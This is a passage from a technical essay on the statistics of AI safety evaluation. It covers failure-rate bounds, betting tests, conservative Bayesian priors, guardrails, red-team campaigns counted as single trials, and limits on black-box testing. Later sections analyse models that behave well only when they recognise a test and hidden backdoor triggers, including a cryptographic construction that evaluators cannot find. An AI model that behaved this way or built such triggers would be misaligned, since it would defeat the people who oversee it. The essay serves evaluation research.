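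- If the stake is zero at some value of p, Forecaster announces that value, so there is no bet.
- If the stake is positive for every p, Forecaster announces 1. Sceptic then pays the full price for a ticket that can't return more than it cost.
- If the stake is negative for every p, Forecaster announces 0, and Sceptic again cannot gain.

A calibration check is one such betting strategy. A sceptic might notice that events with forecasts near 30% have happened more than 30% of the time, and bet on the event whenever the forecast is near 30%. A Forecaster who defends against bets of this kind at every forecast level will be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent chooses.

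*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes defensive forecasting as correcting past mistakes without predicting anything. In its simplest example, the only aim is for the average forecast to match the overall frequency of the event, and the method reduces to repeating the last outcome. Applied to an AI model, it would give failure a probability of 1 just after every failure and 0 at all other times. After a million uses, the average forecast would be within one in a million of the observed failure rate, yet the method would never warn of an isolated failure.

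The theorem holds even for the sequence that defeats every forecaster, in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. On this sequence, defensive forecasts move ever closer to 0.5, and the event happens about half the time. Forecasts just below 0.5 are still always too low, and those just above it are always too high, but the theorem's smooth checks cannot distinguish 0.4999 from 0.5001, and neither can an observer who sees the forecasts to limited precision.

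*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that a little randomness protects Forecaster even against checks with a sharp cutoff. For example, instead of announcing 0.52, Forecaster could announce 0.50 with probability 0.6 and 0.55 with probability 0.4. The opponent may know these probabilities but must choose the outcome before the draw.

Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the system. A forecaster who gives every request a 1% chance of failure is calibrated if 1% of requests fail, but cannot tell which ones to block. A sceptic who looks at the prompts could beat this forecaster by betting on failure whenever a request is of a risky type. The forecaster can defend against that bet too, but only by using the prompts, and only if the sceptic reveals the betting strategy before the forecast.

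Coverage over a long series is just as easy to achieve without knowledge. Perdomo and Recht give a method that meets its coverage target without looking at any data. Applied to AI safety, such a method would report an upper bound on the failure rate of 100% for 95 of every 100 models and 0% for the other five. At least 95% of its bounds would be correct, but none would be useful.

A defensive forecaster needs to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. The forecasts that Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4 before its release could not have been calibrated in this way, because no outcomes from real use existed yet. The accuracy of these forecasts is therefore better evidence of knowledge than an equally good record from a forecaster who could correct errors along the way.

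### Comparison with p-values and Bayes factors

A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so a capital of 20 gives a p-value of 0.05. But the reciprocal of a p-value is not generally a valid e-value. One standard conversion turns a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value of only about 2.2, and gives an e-value of 20 only when the p-value is as low as 0.000625. Rejecting a hypothesis with an e-value usually takes more extreme data than rejecting it with a p-value, because e-values give a stronger guarantee.

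Chugg and colleagues point out that a p-value can depend on what the researchers would have done if the data had been different. Suppose a team plans to pass a model if it has no failures in 3,000 tests. If it has exactly one, the team will continue to 4,742 tests and pass the model if there are no more failures. Either rule, used alone, would pass a model with a failure rate of 0.001 at most 5% of the time, but the combined plan would pass it 7.6% of the time. The usual p-value is therefore invalid even if the first 3,000 tests are clean and the team never uses its second option. The tester's running capital avoids this problem because it depends only on bets the tester actually placed.

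The Bayes factor is the Bayesian counterpart of an e-value. It is a likelihood ratio that averages over a prior when a hypothesis covers many failure rates. If the hypothesis under test is a single rate, the Bayes factor against it is an e-value. Otherwise it usually isn't, because an e-value must be fair at every rate the hypothesis allows, and the Bayes factor is only guaranteed to be fair on average over the prior.

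The difference can be large. Under a uniform prior, 19 clean tests give a Bayes factor of about 20 for a failure rate "below 0.001" against "at least 0.001", because most rates above 0.001 are so high that 19 clean tests would be nearly impossible. But a model that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass those tests 98% of the time. A bettor who has to allow for that model would end with only 1.02 times the starting capital, even after staking everything on each test. The Bayesian's probability that the rate is below 0.001 rises only from 0.1% to 2%, so the Bayesian is not misled either. But it would be wrong to treat the Bayes factor of 20 as if it had the 5% error limit of an e-value of 20.

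E-values have the opposite limitation, because they give no probability that the model is safe. Suppose a tester reaches a capital of 20 by betting on a rate of 0.0001 against 0.001, and a regulator considers only those two rates. The probability of the lower rate is now 95% if the regulator began with even odds, but 17% if the regulator initially thought the higher rate 100 times as likely. Converting the capital to a probability therefore still requires a prior.

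A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis under test, but it does not confirm the alternative that the tester bet on. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the file-compression program zip to test random number generators. If zip can shorten a string of supposedly random bits, that is evidence against randomness, but it doesn't mean that zip describes how the bits arose. In the same way, a capital of 20 supports the claim "below 0.001" but not the claim "0.0001".

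A small e-value does not necessarily favour the hypothesis either. Suppose 6,000 tests produce three failures, an observed rate of 0.0005. The tester who stakes 90% ends with about 0.22, losing money because the bet was on a rate of 0.0001. That loss does not support "at least 0.001", since the same record is 2.5 times as probable at a rate of 0.0005 as at 0.001.

E-values are also less objective than they look, because they depend on the choice of bet. After 3,000 clean tests, a sceptic who stakes everything multiplies the starting capital by 20.1, one who bets on a rate of 0.0001 by 14.9, and one who bets on 0.0005 by 4.5. A developer who reported the largest of the three after seeing the data would lose the 5% guarantee. The average, 13.2, is a valid e-value, because a single sceptic could have earned it by dividing the starting capital equally among the three bets. Chugg and colleagues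 accept this criticism but reply that p-values and Bayes factors also depend on the analyst's choices. A regulator can resolve the problem by requiring developers to register their betting strategy before testing starts.

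## Wrong priors and wrong models of the data

An analyst can be wrong about a model's likely failure rate before testing begins, or about how the test results arise. A mistaken belief about the rate distorts a Bayesian posterior and can slow a betting test, but leaves a frequentist bound unchanged. A mistaken assumption about how the results arise, such as treating dependent tests as independent, can undermine all three.

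### One mistaken belief in three calculations

Suppose a developer believes that a model fails about once in 10,000 uses, but it actually fails once in 500. A Bayesian can express the developer's belief as a Beta(1, 9999) prior, which has a mean of 0.0001 and puts 95% probability on a failure rate below 0.0003 before any test. Someone who started with a uniform prior would need to run 9,998 tests without a failure to reach the same distribution, which the developer assumes without running any.

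3,000 tests should produce about six failures if the true failure rate is one in 500. Suppose there are exactly six. The developer's posterior is then Beta(7, 12993), which still gives a 97% probability that the failure rate is below 0.001, although the observed rate is 0.002. With a uniform prior, that probability would be 3%. If the model keeps failing at the same rate, the mean of the developer's posterior does not reach 0.001 until about 9,000 tests and 18 failures.

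The belief can affect only the test plan, not the frequentist 95% upper bound, which is about 0.0039 after six failures in 3,000 tests. A developer who expects no failures may choose a plan that allows none, and the model will then almost certainly fail the test.

In a betting test, the sceptic's belief determines the stakes. A sceptic who thinks the failure rate is 0.0001, and bets against the hypothesis that it is at least 0.001, stakes 90% of the capital on each answer being clean. After 2,994 clean answers and six failures, a starting capital of 1 has shrunk to about 0.000015. The mistaken belief caused this loss, but it did not make the model look safe. The 5% limit on false passes holds whatever the sceptic believes.

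However, a mistaken bet can delay a safe model. Suppose the true rate is 0.0001 but the sceptic bets on 0.0009, and so stakes only 10% of the capital each time. Each clean test then multiplies the capital by 0.9991/0.999, or about 1.0001, and reaching 20 takes about 29,900 clean tests instead of 3,327. The opposite mistake is worse for the developer. If the true rate is 0.0009 and the sceptic bets on 0.0001, each failure destroys 90% of the capital and the clean tests in between do not recover the loss, so the model will probably never pass even though it meets the threshold.

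More data can correct the Beta(1, 9999) prior because it gives some weight to every failure rate. A prior that gives no weight to rates above 0.001 can never lead to the conclusion that the rate is higher, however often the model fails. This difference matters less for very rare failures, because the tests that would correct a bad prior may never take place.

### Stating only part of a belief

A Beta(1, 9999) prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and few assessors know that much before testing. Zhao and colleagues point out that a convenient formula adds assumptions the assessor cannot justify. A large amount of data would outweigh these assumptions, but with few or no failures the conclusion can depend heavily on them.

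Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 0.001". Infinitely many priors are consistent with such a statement. The assessor looks for the one that gives the safety claim the lowest posterior probability after the tests, and reports that probability.

Suppose the assessor's only belief, held with probability θ, is that the failure rate is at most 0.0001, and the claim is that the rate is at most 0.001. A clean record becomes less likely as the failure rate rises, which determines the least favourable prior:

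- The probability θ has to go somewhere between 0 and 0.0001. A clean record is least likely at the top of this range, so all of θ goes to 0.0001.
- The remaining 1 − θ can go anywhere above 0.0001. It hurts the claim most just above 0.001, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as a false claim allows.

By Bayes's rule, the worst-case confidence in the claim is

θ × 0.9999^n / [θ × 0.9999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.999^n].

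The n clean tests multiply the odds θ/(1 − θ) by (0.9999/0.999)^n. For 3,000 tests this factor is 14.9, which is also the final capital of a sceptic who bets on 0.0001 against 0.001. The conservative Bayesian therefore gets the same evidence from the tests as the sceptic, then combines it with a prior belief.

| Belief before testing that the rate is at most 0.0001 | Worst-case confidence in at most 0.001 after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
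|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 830 |
| 50% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 62% | 5,710 |

The method removes the unjustified details of a prior but keeps its central belief. The Beta(1, 9999) prior puts 63% probability on a rate of at most 0.0001. An assessor who keeps only this part of the prior has a worst-case confidence of 96% after 3,000 clean tests, compared with 99.9998% under the full prior. But the 96% depends on the 63%, and is unjustified if the 63% is wishful thinking. An assessor who starts with 90% belief in the same bound needs only 830 clean tests to reach 95% confidence, and a model with a failure rate of 0.001 would pass those tests 44% of the time.

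The value of θ therefore needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed the same checks and deriving θ from the share that turned out to be free of safety faults. They are writing about the relatively simple backup systems that bring a self-driving car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A developer of a new language model would have trouble finding a record of comparable systems.

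### From doubt about a rate to an expected rate

Some decisions need an expected failure rate rather than a confidence level. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, derived a worst-case value for it. Suppose an expert claims that the failure rate is at most y, with doubt x, so that the claim has probability 1 − x. The least favourable prior puts the probability 1 − x at y itself and the probability x at 1, meaning certain failure. The probability that the next use fails is then at most

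y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

The doubt x affects the bound as much as the rate y does, and x is usually far larger. An expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million can guarantee only an expected rate of about 1% or less, which allows up to 10,000 expected failures in a million uses.

Bishop and colleagues were responding to an argument they had met in the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The original target for the software in its main protection system was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence that it met this target. At one stage, people seemed to reason that a claim of one in 1,000 would be so cautious that they could treat it as the true value. Under the formula, an expert must be 99.91% confident that the rate is below 0.0001 to treat 0.001 as the failure probability.

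Clean tests quickly lower the worst-case expected failure rate because they rule out rates near 1. With 99% confidence in a rate of at most 0.0005, the worst-case expected rate falls from 0.0105 before testing to 0.00057 after 50 clean tests and 0.000504 after 1,000. It can never fall below 0.0005, since the least favourable prior puts no probability on lower rates. An expert can get past this limit by giving some probability to the system having no faults, but that is hard to justify for a language model, which normally gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability.

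The least favourable prior also depends on the question. For the assessor who is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0001 and has seen 3,000 clean tests, confidence in a rate of at most 0.001 is lowest when the remaining 10% of the prior probability sits just above 0.001. The expected failure rate is highest, at 0.000113, when that 10% sits at about 0.00045. An assessor who uses the worst prior for one question to answer the other will underestimate the risk.

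### Failures, coarse records and changed conditions

Under conservative Bayesian inference, a single failure can reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later success can restore it. This happens when the assessor has said only that the failure rate is probably at most 0.0001, because the least favourable prior can then put all of that belief on a rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by setting a lower limit on the rate, such as the chance of a tyre failure that even perfect driving software could not prevent. If the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.0001 and the lower limit is one in a million, one failure in 3,000 tests gives a worst-case confidence of 15% that the rate is at most 0.001, compared with 99% if there were no failures.

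Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a more general problem, in which an assessor gives probabilities for several ranges of failure rates and wants the chance that a given number of future uses will all be clean. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests give a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior puts on three ranges of failure rates: below one in a million, between there and a second boundary, and above that boundary. For this forecast and two others that also need 4,602 clean tests under the uniform prior, the worst prior matching those probabilities needed between 39,294 and 51,882. Most of the original result's apparent strength therefore came from the smooth shape of the uniform prior.

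One failure raises the requirement for the 46-use forecast to 9,229 tests under the uniform prior and to between 52,320 and 62,567 in the worst case. If the second boundary is above about 0.0002, no number of clean tests is enough after a failure, because the worst-case prior then puts all the probability for the lowest range at a rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out, and all the probability for the middle range at its upper end. Salako and Muhammad also warn against restarting the count after repairing a fault. It is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing.

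Less detailed records can make a system look safer. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Until it fails, a log that separates these two kinds of failure supports the same conclusion as one that only counts failures.

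After a single missed danger, the two logs lead to different conclusions. Suppose the assessor has set a lower limit on the total failure rate but not on the rate of each kind of failure. Under the least favourable prior, a good monitor then produces only false alarms. A missed danger in the detailed log rules this out, so the worst-case confidence falls to zero permanently. The coarse log records only that a failure occurred, which is consistent with a good monitor under that prior, so enough clean decisions will restore the lost confidence. Even a cautious assessor can therefore reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion from the coarse log. If the assessor sets a separate lower limit for each kind of failure, confidence can recover with the detailed log too. An AI developer who records only "policy violation", without the type of harm, would face the same problem.

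Partial beliefs can also link two sets of tests. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) examined how far a self-driving car's clean record in winter supports a claim about summer. Their assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0001 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They calculate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios support the summer claim about as much as 120 clean summer ones. The benefit of more winter driving levels off because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about how the seasons compare. The same reasoning could apply to an AI model whose users change, if the developer can justify believing that the new uses are no riskier than the old. The framework does not yet cover changes to the system itself, such as retraining.

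### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Conservative Bayesian inference considers many priors for a single failure rate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply a similar caution to whole theories of how the world works in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They want a guardrail that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. Each theory implies a probability of harm, and Bayes's rule assigns each theory a posterior probability based on the data so far.

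Averaging over the theories can hide a danger. Suppose an action is harmless under nine of ten equally plausible theories and has a 50% chance of causing harm under the tenth. The average probability of harm is 5%, but if the tenth theory is true, the actual probability is 50%. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible and use its probability of harm as an upper bound.

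When the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm and picks the theory with the largest product. With enough data, the true theory will have the highest posterior, so another theory can match or beat its product only if it assigns a probability of harm at least as high. The chosen theory's probability of harm is therefore at least the true one. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

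An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The proof again uses Ville's inequality. One divided by the posterior of the true theory behaves like the capital of a bettor who spreads money over all the theories and bets against the true one. If the true theory's prior is 0.01, this capital starts at 100 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000, so there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior always stays above 0.0005.

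The guardrail can use this to decide which theories to keep. It ranks them by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. In the example, if α is below 0.0005, the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 95%. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm that any listed theory assigns to an action is an upper bound on the true probability, even though no one knows which theory is true.

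A low α makes the guardrail very cautious, because many false theories also stay on the list. Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions and any reward above a threshold causes an explosion. There were 1,024 equally probable settings of the hidden rewards, so a 95% guarantee required α to be below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the agent died often, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging.

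### What if the true theory is missing?

In the game, the true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates. Both theorems require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of causing harm through a mechanism that none of the theories include, and every theory puts the chance of harm at 0.1% or less. The most pessimistic theory then gives a bound of at most 0.1%, and the guardrail allows the action.

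*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that checking the condition would require verifying that the system's theories describe the world well enough to predict harm, which is much of the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected this note under its rule against AI-written posts, but the objection is sound. The note does exaggerate when it says that nothing remains if the condition fails. Bengio and colleagues point out that in that case, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the true distribution. But a theory can predict ordinary observations almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

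Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles to practical use. No one can yet compute the required posteriors or search efficiently for a cautious theory in a realistic setting. A neural network that approximates the posteriors will make errors, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. Harm also needs a definition that a theory can assign a probability to. Records of past harm cannot show in advance whether the system should use a theory that predicts harm or one that predicts recorded harm, because both fit the data equally well until the recording fails.

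Later work either keeps the central condition or moves it elsewhere. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is used to high rewards and believes that very large losses are possible. Unfamiliar plans therefore look risky to it, and it hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward falls too low. The proof assumes that the true environment has a positive prior weight w. The bound on how far the agent can lag behind its best mentor grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, so a small weight weakens the guarantee only a little, but a weight of zero removes it.

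In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system trained only to approximate a Bayesian posterior is unlikely to pursue hidden goals. Their guarantee measures safety by that posterior rather than by the truth, and they state that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

### Doubts about independence

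So far the analysts have been wrong about the world but right about how a failure rate produces test results. The formula (1 − p)^n for a clean record assumes independent tests with a constant rate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when an assessor doubts this. They use a model in which every test has the same overall failure rate p, but a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. The probability of n clean tests is then

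(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n−1).

If λ equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. With a failure rate of 0.001, the chance of 3,000 tests without a failure is 5% for independent tests, 22% for λ = 0.5 and 74% for λ = 0.9. At λ = 1, every test repeats the result of the first, and the chance is 99.9% however many tests there are.

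This damages the three kinds of claim in different ways:

- The frequentist bound loses its coverage. With λ = 0.9, a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 passes a test that should stop it 95% of the time in 74% of cases.
- The Bayesian overrates the evidence. The likelihood ratio between rates of 0.0005 and 0.001 after 3,000 clean tests is about 1.2, instead of the 4.5 that independence would give.
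- The sceptic profits from overgenerous odds, as with prompts that share a template. With λ = 0.9, the chance that a failure follows a clean test is only about 0.0001, but the odds are still those for 0.001. The winnings are good evidence that a failure seldom follows a success, but not that the overall rate is below 0.001.

An assessor who is unsure whether tests are independent can include that doubt in the prior. Suppose the assessor gives 90% probability to independent tests with a failure rate of 0.0001, 9% to independent tests with a rate just above 0.001, and 1% to tests that have this higher rate but all repeat the first result. Confidence in a rate of at most 0.001 rises from 90% to about 98% after 4,500 clean tests, then falls to 38% after 50,000 and below 1% after 100,000. Even a model with a failure rate of 0.0001 should fail about five times in 50,000 independent tests, so such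 a long clean record suggests that the tests are not independent.

Salako and Zhao prove that this happens in general. If an assessor gives any probability to positive dependence, their worst-case confidence eventually falls to zero as clean tests accumulate, while the confidence of an assessor who assumes independence approaches certainty. Doubts about negative dependence, in which failures are spread more evenly than they would be by chance, had no visible effect in their examples. The fall also depends on ruling out a failure rate of zero. In preliminary results that gave a perfect system some prior probability, the two assessors agreed much more closely.

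Evaluators should therefore investigate a record that looks too good. Salako and Zhao mention that the tests may be too easy or the scorer may miss failures. An AI model might also behave well only when it recognises a test.

### Failure rates that change

If the failure rate varies from test to test but the tests remain independent, the bound from a clean record (one with no failures) still holds for the average rate during testing. For a given average, a clean record is most likely when all the rates are equal, so variation only makes the bound more conservative. But the bound does not cover the failure rate after testing ends.

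A Bayesian who assumes a constant failure rate pools old and new data. Suppose a model completes 100,000 uses without a failure, and then an update raises its failure rate to 0.002. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean reaches 0.001 only after about 100,000 more uses and 200 failures.

A sceptic with a single running capital has a similar problem. After 100,000 clean uses, a sceptic who stakes 90% each time has multiplied the starting capital by more than 10³⁹, and loses these winnings only after about 24,000 uses of the updated model, with almost 50 failures. The evidence is valid throughout, but it refutes only the hypothesis that the failure rate was at least 0.001 in every use, so the rate could now be 0.001 or higher.

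### Small errors and growing data

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) show in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* that a model of the data that is nearly right can still lead a Bayesian to conclusions that are far from right. They study how much the conclusions can change when a very similar model replaces the original. One of their measures of similarity is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. They conclude that, under this measure, an analyst cannot safely be "just a little bit wrong", even with an arbitrarily large finite sample.

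The assessor who doubted independence shows how this can happen. Without the 1% doubt, that assessor would be practically certain after 50,000 clean tests that the rate is at most 0.001. Moving 1% of the prior probability to dependent tests changes the probability of any event before testing by at most one percentage point, yet it cuts confidence after the 50,000 tests to 38%. If only 0.01% were moved, confidence would fall below 50% after about 91,000 clean tests instead of 45,000. Confidence falls because dependence predicts the actual record far better than the rest of the prior does. However, Owhadi and colleagues consider the worst of all similar models, which may be one that nobody would seriously propose.

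More data can also make a Bayesian's predictions worse when the model is wrong in an ordinary way. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data around a flat line. About half the points had random noise, and the other half lay exactly on the line at a single spot. They then fitted curves of increasing complexity, using models that assumed equal noise everywhere. The flat line was among the candidates and had a substantial prior probability, but as the sample grew, the posterior moved to ever more complex curves, which predicted new points badly. When they made the noise equal, the problem disappeared.

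Their remedy, called SafeBayes, is to learn more slowly. It replaces the likelihood in Bayes's rule with the likelihood raised to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

At η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. SafeBayes chooses η by checking how well the posterior would have predicted each new observation from the earlier ones. In one experiment with 100 points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and the predictions became good again. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that it is not yet known how often such failures occur with real data.

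When no test fails, raising the likelihood to the power η is the same as counting each test as a fraction η of a test. At η = 0.4, the 3,000 clean tests count as 1,200, and with a uniform prior the probability that the failure rate is below 0.001 falls from 95% to 70%. However, as with the correction for prompts that share a template, a clean record cannot be used to show that η should be below 1, because a larger η gives each next success a higher probability and so predicts the record better.

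## Adversaries and models that adapt to the test

Three parties can adapt to a safety test. An evaluator may choose each prompt based on earlier answers. Users may search for prompts that make the model fail. The model may behave differently in tests than in real use.

An adaptive evaluator, who chooses each prompt based on earlier answers, weakens a safety claim the least. Betting tests and adaptive audits already allow for this, and a Bayesian analysis can too. Given the answers so far, the choice of the next prompt doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The Bayesian still has to specify how likely a failure is on that prompt, which is harder for a hand-picked prompt than for a random one. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes a fixed number of randomly drawn prompts, so an evaluator who departs from that plan has to derive a new bound for the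 procedure they followed.

Users and models that adapt are harder to deal with because they change what happens outside the test. None of the three notions of probability can account for that change without a further assumption.

### Users who search for failures

Someone who wants a harmful answer is unlikely to give up after one refusal. If each of k varied attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

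1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 0.001, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1% in 10 attempts, 9.5% in 100, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. A model that only just meets the claim "fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses" will therefore probably give a harmful answer to anyone who tries 1,000 times. To keep that person's chance of success below 5%, the failure rate has to be below about 0.00005, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58,400 tests without a failure.

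A user who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps rewording the same bad idea will do worse. A successful user may also publish the prompt, and others can then succeed on their first attempt.

Even when no adversary is searching for failures, a bound on the average failure rate does not protect every user. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A driver in a snowy region meets those conditions on nearly every trip, so the average is a poor estimate of that driver's risk. If a million people use a model equally often and its average failure rate is 0.001, the model could fail every time for 1,000 of them, or one time in ten for 10,000 of them, and never for anyone else. To bound the risk for the worst-off users, a tester has to know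 who they are and test the model on their uses separately.

### Why a red-team campaign is one trial

Testers can imitate determined users by asking experts to attack the model. Suppose ten experts make 100 attempts each, and none succeeds. Treating these as 1,000 independent tests gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate per attempt. But the experts base each attempt on the model's last answer, so the attempts are neither independent nor alike. An expert who starts from a mistaken idea may use all 100 attempts on variations of it.

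The independent unit is the whole campaign. If ten campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the share of such campaigns that would succeed is 26%, a much weaker result than counting every prompt would give. For Kaur, repeating a campaign means starting from the beginning with a different operator or random seed, and carrying nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the statistics in their own favour by counting prompts instead, because this multiplies the sample size by the number of prompts in each campaign.

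If 59 campaigns of 1,000 attempts each all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such campaigns would succeed, even if the attempts within each campaign depend on one another. Counting campaigns this way takes 59,000 prompts, almost the same as the 58,400 independent tests needed above. The conclusion covers only attackers like the ones in the test, because a more skilled or more patient attacker belongs to a different population.

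The earlier red team would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a Bayesian divides the odds of danger by nine after one failed campaign. If the team would break 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five failed campaigns together would divide the odds by only 7.6.

Kaur warns that success rates measured on other dangerous models overstate the evidence if the model under test behaves differently when it infers that someone is testing it. Suppose a dangerous model would recognise half of the team's campaigns and resist them, so that the team's success rate against it falls from 90% to 45%. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 1.6 instead of 9.

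### A model that behaves well only in tests

Suppose an analyst assigns a prior probability of 99% to the hypothesis that a model never fails, and 1% to the hypothesis that it behaves well whenever it recognises a test but fails in one real use in ten. If the model recognises a test, a clean result is certain under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of the second hypothesis stays at 1% however many such tests the model passes.

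Tests provide evidence only if some of them pass for real use. Suppose the model fails to recognise one test in 1,000, and fails that test with probability 0.1. Each test then has a 0.0001 chance of exposing it, and the probability of 3,000 clean tests is 0.9999^3000, or about 0.74. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the model behaves differently in tests is now

0.01 × 0.74 / (0.01 × 0.74 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0074.

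Three thousand tests without a failure have lowered the probability of this scenario from 1% to 0.74%. The analyst should still expect about 740 failures in a million real uses from this scenario alone, down from 1,000 before testing.

| Share of tests the model does not recognise | Probability of test-dependent behaviour after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to lower it to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
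| None | 1% | No number is enough |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97% | 231,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.74% | 23,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05% | 2,310 |
| 1 in 10 | Practically zero | 230 |

Getting the model to mistake ten times as many tests for real use is therefore worth as much as running ten times as many tests. This is one reason Williams and colleagues replay real conversations instead of writing artificial ones.

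The frequentist and game-theoretic notions do no better. In the example with one unrecognised test in 1,000, the model's failure rate in tests is 0.0001. The frequentist upper bound of 0.000998 is therefore correct for the tests, but it is about a hundred times too low for real use. The sceptic who turns 1 into 20.1 has good evidence only that the model seldom fails in tests. The Bayesian can at least state the suspicion as a prior, but has to defend the 1% with evidence from elsewhere.

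### Lower bounds on the evaluator's error

Srivastava uses this problem to derive limits on any "black-box" evaluator, who sees only the model's outputs. The evaluator has to estimate the expected loss per real use, on a scale from 0 to 1. An unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one unless the input contains a hidden trigger. The trigger occurs in at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of real inputs, and it raises the expected loss by L.

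A passive evaluator draws m test inputs at random. Whatever formula this evaluator uses, the average error for either the safe or the unsafe model will be at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The factor (1 − ε)^m is the probability that no test contains the trigger. When none does, the evaluator sees the same outputs from both models, although their losses in real use differ by at least δL. The evaluator's best guess is then the midpoint, which is wrong by half the difference for each model. The factor of 1/4 is smaller than this half because of the method of proof, so the bound is cautious.

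Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 10,000 and in half of all real uses, and always causes a loss of 1. After 1,000 tests, the bound on the average error is 0.11, although the true loss is either 0 or 0.5. More tests help once there are enough of them to hit the trigger. If it occurs in one test in 1,000, the evaluator needs 1,000 tests on average to see it once and 2,996 for a 95% chance of seeing it, which is the rule of three applied to the trigger instead of the failure.

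Srivastava also considers triggers that only sometimes cause a failure, as in the 1% example, where the model fails one time in ten when it doesn't recognise a test. The same argument gives a minimum average error of (0.1/4) × 0.9999^3000, or about 0.019. A claim of one failure in 1,000 uses needs an estimate nearly twenty times more accurate.

An adaptive evaluator may choose any input, using all earlier answers. Srivastava's proof for this case scatters the trigger over the possible inputs by a random rule, so that each input has a chance ε of containing it and the answers to earlier inputs give no hint about the next. However cleverly the evaluator searches, the chance of finding the trigger in m attempts is at most mε. The average error is at least

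(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound is much smaller than the passive one because it contains ε instead of δ. With ε = 0.0001, L = 1 and 1,000 attempts, it is about 0.00002. A trigger scattered at random is about as rare in real use as in tests, so missing it does little harm on average.

A trigger can be undiscoverable in tests and common in real use only if someone outside the test knows where it is. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct such a case, in which the model checks whether an input satisfies a secret mathematical relation. Whoever holds the key can make every real input satisfy the relation, while an evaluator without the key has practically no chance of finding an input that does. The construction relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the evaluator can compute the underlying function.

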